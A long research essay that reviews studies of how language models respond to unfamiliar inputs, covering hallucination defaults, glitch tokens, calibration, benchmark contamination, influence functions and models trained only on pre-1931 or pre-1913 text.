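In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable must take one of a fixed set of values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. In some of these puzzles nearly all the rules can hold at once, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture states that telling these two kinds apart is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

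Neither model can have copied its answer, but it is less clear that either faced an unfamiliar input. The statement of a famous open problem appears in textbooks, lectures and surveys, so its wording is very familiar. Only the correct output was missing from the training data. The unfamiliar inputs came later, as the model wrote partial arguments on the way to a proof and each one became part of its input.

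Related results were familiar as well. In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces, and in 2018 Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker conjecture related to the Unique Games Conjecture. A proof can be new as a whole even if every step is of a known kind, just as an Othello board can be new while all its rows of discs are familiar. Moshkovitz's judgement is strong evidence that the main construction was not already in the literature, but it does not show how far the individual steps were from earlier ones.

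Search may also explain much of this success. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a valid proof on any attempt. If it makes 50,000 independent attempts, and a proof checker rejects the failures, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. But a model that responds sensibly once in 10,000 tries would be useless to someone with an unusual question and no way to check the answer. Practice is a third possible explanation, because developers train models on large numbers of maths problems with checkable answers, and general skill at finding proofs could carry over to a new problem. None of this rules out a world model, and a model that represented the mathematical objects accurately would need fewer attempts. However, readers cannot tell from a finished proof how the model found it.

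Historical ciphers differ from theorems because the input itself is unfamiliar. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (Agence France-Presse, October 2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. A single success is hard to judge without knowing how many attempts failed, so results on a list drawn up beforehand are better evidence.

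But the strange text encodes ordinary correspondence. The simplest kind of cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but some 30 letters of text are usually enough to identify the right one, because all the others produce gibberish. The solver needs to know what normal writing in the language looks like, which is what language models learn best. This is state inference in which the solver can check the answer, and computer programs have long solved simple ciphers by trying keys and counting common letter combinations. The more elaborate ciphers of Napoleon's time demand far more skill, but a solver can still recognize a correct solution because the resulting text makes sense.

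The disguised puzzles exchange the letters of a language, which is a kind of cipher. A model that can decode old enciphered correspondence might therefore recognise disguised Finnish, restore the original spelling and use what it knows of the language. The puzzles' short length makes this harder, but the rules that keep them solvable also limit the possible exchanges, so high scores by future models will be weaker evidence of reasoning from the examples than they were in 2025.

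Models have performed less impressively on tasks without such a check. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

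These results are compatible with the proofs. A model can use a proof checker or the readability of a letter to tell which of its attempts has succeeded, but it has no such signal for a research report. The law-discovery agents had the same difficulty and passed over the best formula on their own lists. If poor selection is the main problem, models should do much better on Epoch's research tasks when they produce many attempts and an expert chooses among them. If the models still only reuse existing ideas under those conditions, they are limited by what they can produce.

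## What models do when they do not know

A model that has no way to check its answer can still respond sensibly by saying that it doesn't know. It may instead fall back on a default answer that hardly depends on the input, follow whichever part of the input is familiar, or invent something. These behaviours overlap, since "I don't know" can be a default answer.

### The best guess without looking

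In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on inputs increasingly unlike their training data, for example by rotating handwritten digits or replacing photographs with sketches. The outputs drifted towards a constant, which was often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, that guess is the frequency of each label in the training data. If 70% of the training reviews are favourable, the classifier's best guess is that any review has a 70% chance of being favourable. Researchers had commonly expected networks to behave more erratically far from their training data and to be confident in their wrong answers.

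The explanation lies in how a layer of a network computes its output. In simplified form, the output is

Wφ(x) + b,

where φ(x) stands for the features of the input, W for the learned weights and b for a learned constant. Training tunes W to the directions in which the features of training inputs lie. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly in other directions, so Wφ(x) is smaller, and it shrinks further from layer to layer until the constants dominate. In the review example, a constant of 0.85 on its own corresponds to 70% favourable. A glowing review in familiar language might add 3, which gives 98%. If strange wording reduces the 3 to 0.3, the output is 76%.

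Whether this default is safe depends on what the network learned to output. In one test, a network could name the object in a picture or abstain. The reward was +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess earned 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. Abstaining was therefore the default for a network trained to predict these rewards, and it abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier, for which "abstain" was never the right label in training, almost never abstained. The two networks earned similar rewards on ordinary pictures, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference.

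The default also depends on how common each label is. If 90% of the pictures had shown cars, blindly guessing "car" would have earned 0.5 on average, more than abstaining, and the reward-predicting network would have defaulted to "car" on unreadable pictures.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Images altered to fool a network moved its outputs away from the default. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages for noisy photographs, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The evidence for text is thin because only one of the eight datasets contained text, and the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the classifier got wrong. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could have produced some of the drift toward the default.

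### How fine-tuning sets the default

For next-token prediction, the best constant guess would be the overall frequency of each token, which is useless as an answer to a question. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposed that fine-tuned language models default instead to the response that would best fit the fine-tuning questions they could not answer from their pretraining, if they had to respond without seeing the question.

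They tested this by fine-tuning copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. One copy was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second copy was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third copy was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but these were not assigned specifically to unfamiliar questions, and its responses did not vary with familiarity.

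Rewards had a similar effect. Two more copies of the model earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. The first also lost 3 points for "I don't know", so a wrong guess was no worse than abstaining, and it guessed. The second lost nothing for "I don't know", so answering raised its expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%. It abstained more often as the questions became less familiar.

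This is good evidence that training determines whether a model guesses, but in a narrow setting. The experiment measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the original model answered it, so it could not separate unfamiliar questions from hard ones. The test questions were also of the same kind as the fine-tuning questions. A model that has learned to admit ignorance about trivia might not do so about a chess position.

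Developers' usual practice resembles the reward that encouraged guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that invented answers persist because most tests penalise uncertainty. Suppose a model knows 20 of 100 answers and has a 5% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses the rest, it gets 24 right and 76 wrong on average, whereas if it abstains, it gets 20 right and none wrong. A test that counts only correct answers ranks the guesser higher. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored rather than add new tests for invented answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that a model trained on their preferences learns to sound confident.

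*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the true answer for every possible input. By this standard, "I don't know" is also a failure when a true answer exists, so the proof doesn't rule out a model that avoids false statements by abstaining.

### When only the combination is new

Sometimes every part of a prompt is familiar and only the combination is new. *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, a comment on an online forum, suggests that a model then mixes its responses to the nearest familiar inputs and drifts to a default response only when it can extract no useful information.

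Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, had already tested a version of the first idea. One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". They compared two idealised accounts of what a language model predicts next. On the local account, it uses only the last word, L, and continues as people usually do after "ate", perhaps with "the". On the global account, it ignores the unexpected word and relies on the earlier text, G. It averages over the words v that would have fitted better, such as "was", and might continue with "cold". The two predictions are

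local: p(next | L)

global: Σᵥ p(next | G, v) · p(v | G).

Bau and Andreas trained small networks on English, Finnish, Chinese and several artificial languages. The local account fitted better for English and the artificial languages, and the global account fitted better for Finnish and Chinese. Combining the two usually fitted better than either alone, and multiplying their probabilities worked slightly better than averaging them. For example, suppose the local account gives "the" 40% and "it" 10%, while the global account gives them 1% and 10%. Averaging ranks "the" higher, but multiplying ranks "it" higher because it is reasonably likely on both accounts.

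The weights of the mixture were chosen to fit the test sentences, which makes the fit look a little better than it is. The English networks were also trained on only 20,000 sentences, so they were very unlikely to recognise a joke about a hungry pizza. But a much larger model can also follow the local cue. In Serval's counting task, Qwen3-8B continued from the altered number in its last answer, despite records that contradicted it.

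The artificial languages illustrate this for world models. Each came from a machine with eight states, and the unexpected symbol was one the machine could not produce from its current state. On the local account, the model relies on the symbol and ignores the state, and on the global account it does the opposite. The model does not treat the contradiction as a sign of error in either case. A chat model can at least reply that its input is contradictory, if its training has made such replies likely.

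### Tokens that training left out

Glitch tokens are a cleaner case of unfamiliar input because the unfamiliar part is a single known token. Developers fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training it, and some of those tokens rarely or never appear in the training text, so the model has little or no chance to learn what they stand for.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to these tokens in early 2023. They asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, then gave the doubtful ones to ChatGPT. This left 374 problem tokens, of which they classed 241 as "merely confused", such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133 or so gave stranger results. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and it often stalled. GPT-3 sometimes misspelled the token, insulted the user or replied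 that it couldn't hear.

"Physics" is a sensible repair, and "I can't hear you" is not a bad response to a token that conveys nothing. GPT-3 also answered with other glitch tokens, such as "SpaceEngineers" when asked to repeat "EStreamFrame". In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, many of these tokens had internal representations close to the average of all tokens. If the same was true of GPT-3, it may have had trouble telling them apart.

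In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo developed a systematic way to find under-trained tokens and found them in many models, where they typically made up about 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Models typically responded to these tokens by inventing strings, repeating themselves or ending the text abruptly.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that glitch tokens still occur in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In its own example, a user asks about "fortawesome", a single token, and the model describes a game about building forts. When the user adds a space and writes "fort awesome", the model correctly describes a library of icons. The answer about forts is more dangerous than the answer "distribute" because nothing about it looks wrong.

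Tang and colleagues repaired such failures without changing the model by replacing each glitch token with shorter tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85.1% of the glitch tokens across ten models. In these cases, the model could do the task but could not reach the right answer from the original token. In world-model terms, it had failed to infer the state but still had the knowledge needed for the next step.

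The 85.1% probably overstates how many unlearned tokens the method repaired. Tang and colleagues counted a token as a glitch if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its letters. By this definition, 17.2% of tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B were glitches, far more than Land and Bartolo found. A model may understand a common word and still miscount its letters, and shorter tokens make counting easier.

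### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A model with an internal signal for unfamiliar names could use it to decide when to abstain. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature active mostly for known entities and another active mostly for unknown ones. The feature for unknown entities responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

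When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and in one example it also refused a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, it refused slightly less often and invented facts about Wilson Brown. The changes were about twice the size of the activations themselves, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally affect answers.

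Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before fine-tuning taught it to refuse. Pretraining apparently produced the features, and fine-tuning then linked them to refusals. This fits the trivia experiment with Llama 2, in which the model answered unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" only when the fine-tuning data had paired that answer with unfamiliar questions.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a similar mechanism that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a refusal are active by default in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model said it had no record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names during the question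 about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The mechanism can also fail on its own. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, which weakened the refusal even though the model did not have the answer. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model refuse. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it could not name a paper.

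Anthropic's researchers say their account is incomplete. They had to change the features by large amounts to get these effects, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

If the account is broadly right, a model is most likely to invent an answer when a question combines a familiar name with an obscure fact. An unfamiliar name may also pass for a familiar one if it has the right form. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* points out that species names follow such a rigid format that a well-made fake can look authentic to a language model or a person.

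### Does confidence fall when the input changes?

A model's low confidence is another possible warning. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model that is well calibrated on familiar inputs may not be well calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tested whether classifiers were less confident on unfamiliar text. The score is the chance that a random unfamiliar text gets lower confidence than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The review classifier trained on films and tested on local businesses scored only 57.5%. A language model scored 98.7% by measuring how unlikely each text was. But the classifier was just as accurate on the business reviews, so lower confidence was not warranted.

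The study included 12 such comparisons between collections of text. The confidence score was between 75.6% and 85.9% in the five where accuracy fell by more than six percentage points, and between 45.1% and 67.1% in the other seven. Confidence was therefore a poor sign that the text was new but a fairly good sign that the classifier would do worse on it, which matters more to a user.

These were small classifiers from 2021 that chose between two or three labels. For larger language models, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that they are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* states that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. The two claims may be compatible, because a multiple-choice question normally includes the right answer among its options, so a model cannot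 invent a paper or a species.

A model may also have a useful internal signal of doubt and still answer. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was active on text about undisclosed or unknown facts. Among questions the model answered, this feature separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 73.2%, where guessing would score 50%.

### What a world model adds

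A world model could improve on these signals by distinguishing between reasons for not knowing. Suppose a user describes the walker on five positions and asks which moves are legal next. If the text puts the walker at position 5 and then moves it right, no state fits, and the sensible response is to point out the error. If the text reports only a single "stay" without giving the starting position, all five states fit, and the model should ask where the walker started. A heuristic based only on the last few moves would give an ordinary answer in both cases.

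The benefit depends on whether the model preserves its uncertainty when it infers the state. If it gives positions 4 and 5 a 50% probability each, its answer can mention both. If it wrongly gives position 4 a 99% probability, it will apply the rules for position 4 correctly and answer as confidently as if the walker were there. Similarly, once a model has taken "fortawesome" to be a game, knowing a lot about games helps it write a convincing description.

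The model also has to act on the signal. Lepori and colleagues could read a grid from a model's activations, but the grid hardly helped the model answer questions. An internal signal for "impossible" could have just as little effect on its answers. Fine-tuning on impossible and unspecified cases might link the signal to a suitable reply, much as it seems to have linked unfamiliar names to refusals.

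Without that connection, more knowledge can make a wrong answer harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Karpathy was plausible because the model had correctly linked him to deep learning and chosen a well-known paper in that field. A model that knew less about him might have refused, or named a paper that was obviously wrong.

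## Telling generalisation from coverage in the training data

A right answer can be hard to interpret, because the model may have generalised or may have learned the answer from a text that contained it. Outsiders cannot check which happened in the leading models, because developers train them on private collections of trillions of tokens, including practice problems with checkable answers and text written by other models. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies of a test question still leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the question and synthetic examples, any of which may lead a model to the answer.

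Without full information about the training data, it is easy to argue in a circle. A sceptic can treat every success as proof that the data contained something similar, and an enthusiast can count every new string as out-of-distribution. To avoid this, researchers have to decide before a test what kind of similarity would count as coverage, and then search the training data for such examples or remove them.

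### Searching for copies and paraphrases

The oldest check searches the training data for word sequences that also occur in a test. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13 words, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for shared runs of 50 characters. Such filters take little compute and catch exact copies, but the GPT-3 filter misses a copy if one word in every dozen has been changed.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much these filters miss. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's published training data for "semantic duplicates" of test questions. These are worded differently from the test question, but a model that learns to solve the duplicate can also solve the test question. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3]]] into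 [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a function that did this by a different method and with different variable names.

To find such cases, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, picked out the training examples closest to each test question, and had Gemini models judge which were duplicates. Every question in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The best filter for overlapping strings would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. These removal rates are low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data for overlapping strings.

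Spiesberger and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and their judge missed some duplicates. However, the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as different. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, but with 100 candidates per question, even a 1% false-positive rate would give 63% of questions at least one false duplicate. False positives matter little for MBPP, where about 40% of the close matches were duplicates. For CodeForces, a safer figure is the 28% of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

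Finding a duplicate of a test question in the training data doesn't show that it helped the model answer the question. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test made up of reasoning problems set in short stories, and measured its accuracy on both halves.

| Test | Duplicates used | Accuracy before | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
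| MuSR | Exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | Semantic | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | Semantic | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Whether the model had seen a particular MuSR question made almost no difference to its accuracy, but training on other questions from the same test added about 20 points. Fine-tuning on texts about similar topics barely changed the score. Spiesberger and colleagues call the 20-point gain shallow generalisation because accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles did not improve. They acknowledge that this comparison is weak, since Olmo 3 scored 28% on those puzzles and guessing would give about 24%. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions also raised accuracy on a second programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the generalisation there was not shallow. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions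 in the fine-tuning data, so some of the gain may have come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR questions into 10,000 training examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than copies trained without the duplicates. The researchers describe this proportion of duplicates as realistic, but they took it from MBPP, which consists of very common programming exercises, and their search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

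A model can train on exact copies of test questions and still get many of them wrong. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that trained on three copies of every question in six benchmarks, plus 10,000 other examples. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained instead on 15,000 clean examples. But it solved 40% of the problems from two recent years of AIME, an American maths contest, after seeing each of them three times. When the same model was trained instead on 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.2% on the six benchmarks. So finding a test question in the training data doesn't show that the model memorised the answer, or that it would have failed without seeing the question.

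### Frequency, tracing and influence

Researchers can also check whether accuracy depends on how often the terms in a question occur in the training text. Multiplying 367 by 3 takes the same steps as multiplying 365 by 3, but 365 appears much more often in text. A model that multiplies should do about equally well on both, while a model that recalls products should do better on 365. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of comparison for GPT-style models trained on a public corpus. The models were consistently more accurate at arithmetic and unit conversion when the terms were common. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent 10% of terms than for the least frequent 10%.

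Those models are long out of date, but frequency still has a strong effect early in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on comparisons such as the areas of two countries or the release years of two films. A heuristic based on frequency dominated the model's choices throughout the first 1,000 training steps.

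Frequency is only a rough proxy for coverage. Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to calculate with. A model may also know how to multiply but represent a rare number badly, much as a model can know about a library of icons and still misread the glitch token that names it. In that case, the frequency effect comes from state inference, and the model's rule for multiplying is intact. *Pythia* (2023) released a family of models with versions saved during training, and counted how often each number had occurred by each saved version. Researchers can therefore follow one number as it becomes more familiar. This comparison is somewhat better because the number's difficulty stays constant, although the model also improves in other ways during training.

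If the training data are public, a tool can search them for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. It finds the longest passages of an output that also occur word for word in the training data. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The tool can then look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary, making about 40 comparisons to search a trillion positions.

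OLMoTrace has trouble when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on extracts of 7 tokens, but on extracts longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. A match also doesn't show that the model relied on the matching text. An output that begins "the slope is the change in y divided by" will match many textbooks, whether or not the model can calculate a slope.

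Influence functions address this problem by estimating how an answer would change if a training document had more weight. For a document x and an answer whose log-probability is f, the influence is

I(x) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here ∇L(x) shows how the loss on the document depends on the model's parameters, H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the overall training loss, and ∇f shows how the answer depends on the parameters. A document with an influence of 1 raises the answer's log-probability by 1, which multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. Calculating influence exactly would require retraining the model without each document in turn, so researchers approximate it.

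Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and its reasoning on 40 mathematical ones. The factual questions were like "What is the tallest mountain in the world?", and the mathematical ones involved two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations.

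The 500 most influential documents for each question contained the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and for 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, they contained the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, although some of the answers were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were combining procedures from many documents rather than retrieving an answer.

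Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is that the 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely for such simple sums, and the slope documents do look suitable to learn from. They also checked the method on a fine-tuning set, where removing the documents it ranked as influential lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But some of the correlation between questions seems to come from the format of the written steps. With the larger model, influence was also slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning drew on a broader set.

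### Whether a learned procedure counts as coverage

Training a model on a few thousand slope calculations covers the rule for calculating slopes, but only a small fraction of the states the rule applies to. The slope between (3, 7) and (5, 13) is (13 − 7)/(5 − 3) = 3, and with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 99 there are 100 million ways to choose the four numbers. A model that gets nearly all of them right after this training has generalised to new states under a familiar rule, but has not shown that it could follow a new rule.

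Asking which inputs a learned procedure handles is more useful than asking whether to call it coverage. One of the influential documents was a JavaScript function that treats vertical lines separately, because two points with the same x-coordinate would cause a division by zero. A model that had learned the slope formula without this exception would do well on nearly every pair of points but fail on a pair like (3, 7) and (3, 13). If researchers predicted that failure from the training data and then observed it, they would know quite precisely what the model had learned.

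Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers could try to include every common task in the training data, so it might hardly matter in practice whether models can generalise beyond it. This strategy can work for tasks that developers anticipate, but it helps less when someone's problem is rare or their situation has changed since the developers collected the data.

### Comparing models trained with and without an example

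Counterfactual memorisation measures directly how much a training example contributes to success on that same example. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it as the expected performance on an example x when x is in the training data, minus the expected performance when it is not:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)].

S is a random training set that contains x, S′ is one that does not, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is its performance on x. Suppose models trained with a question answer it correctly 95% of the time and models trained without it 90% of the time. The counterfactual memorisation is the difference, 5 percentage points, so most of the success does not depend on having seen that question.

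Researchers can use the same set of models to test every example, instead of retraining for each one. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with 400 models trained on different subsets of a dataset. The most strongly memorised texts tended to be unconventional, such as tables, bullet lists, multilingual passages and text in capital letters. If each of 400 models trains on a random half of the data, about 200 of them will have seen any given question. If 190 of those 200 answer it correctly and 180 of the others do, the difference is 5 percentage points. The margin of error is also about 5 points, so 400 models are only just enough to detect the difference.

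The 90% is hard to interpret because the models that never saw the question may have seen a paraphrase. We can address this by extending the definition from a single item to a group, so that we remove every item that shares some property with the question. The invented figures below show how this would distinguish two models on a multiple-choice question with four options. Each row removes more items than the one above it.

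| Removed from training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| The question | 90% | 90% |
| All paraphrases of it | 89% | 45% |
| Everything that leads to the same state | 86% | 30% |
| Everything that uses the same rule | 28% | 26% |

By the original definition, both models have a counterfactual memorisation of 5 points. Model B's success came mostly from paraphrases, while Model A learned a rule from other states and could apply it to this one. In the last row, both models score close to chance, as expected if neither the prompt nor the training data reveals the rule.

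Two of the experiments already described fit this scheme. Leaving a quarter of all games out of Othello-GPT's training removed a group of strings, and it hardly changed the rate of illegal moves. Fine-tuning on MuSR questions of any kind raised the score by about 21 points, and exact copies of a question added only 0.6 points more than copies of other MuSR questions. On MBPP, the exact copy had the larger effect, adding 14 points compared with 2 for the group.

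Removing a large group also makes the training set smaller and changes its mixture, so a fair comparison needs models whose training data had the same amount of unrelated text removed. Making sure the group is complete is harder, because someone has to find every paraphrase, and the Olmo 3 study shows how easily a search for them can go wrong.

### Models that stop at a date

A few teams have trained fairly large models with a known gap in their training data, most simply by using only text from before a certain year. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on the modern web. The modern model did better on average, but the two were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would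 have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the modern model's lead on tests of knowledge.

They also tested talkie and smaller models like it on Python programming, a language that appeared some 60 years after their training text ends. The prompts included a few example programs, and each model got 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than their modern twins, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

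Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, and no text from 1930 or earlier contains Python. But the correct answer differed from the prompt by one character, so a model that copies an example with small random changes could also produce it within 100 attempts. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often talkie changed the right character compared with the wrong ones.

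A gap in the training data is reliable evidence of generalisation only if the filtering worked. Talkie had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can get through in modern introductions to old books or in texts with wrong dates in library catalogues, and a model may learn from only a few of them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from French phrases quoted on English web pages. Leaks matter most when a model succeeds, because they may explain the success. They could only have helped talkie with Python, so its poor results are safer evidence than the one good decoder it wrote.

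Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913 and checked for leaks of later text in two ways. First, they measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of historical events. This probability fell for events from around the cutoff date onwards, while a modern model showed no such fall. Second, they asked the model whether it knew of each event and when it happened. One version gave a fully correct answer for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it.

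That low leak rate probably understates how much later text got through, because a model that recalls only 6.2% of the events it could have read about would also fail to recall most leaked ones. If leaked events are about as memorable as the rest, a visible rate of 0.1% suggests that text about 1% to 2% of later events got through. Under the same strict scoring, talkie showed no leaks, yet it can recall information about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that the library had dated by their first volume.

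Higher surprisal (lower predicted probability) on later text is not a reliable test of a model's training cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model, whose training text ends in 1840, on histories that narrate events year by year before and after that date. Compared with a modern model, Lüshi-1840 had higher surprisal on the later years. But so did other models trained on older text, including one whose training data contained the history used in the test. The later chapters of a history may differ from the earlier ones in vocabulary and subject as well as in date.

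Luo and colleagues also ran one of the cleaner tests of covariate shift in language models. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. The researchers kept scenes that would have made sense before 1800, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of them in an older style. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

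| Model | Training text | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

On the rewritten questions, the modern models got worse, while TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 got better and talkie hardly changed. If the rewriting had only made the questions harder, all five models should have got worse, so familiarity with the style must explain much of the difference. The wording was new to the modern models, but the right answers stayed the same and most of the facts about cooking were familiar. If these models had inferred the state from the text perfectly, their scores would not have changed. Qwen3-4B's score fell by about 12 points, although it remained well above the 25% expected from guessing.

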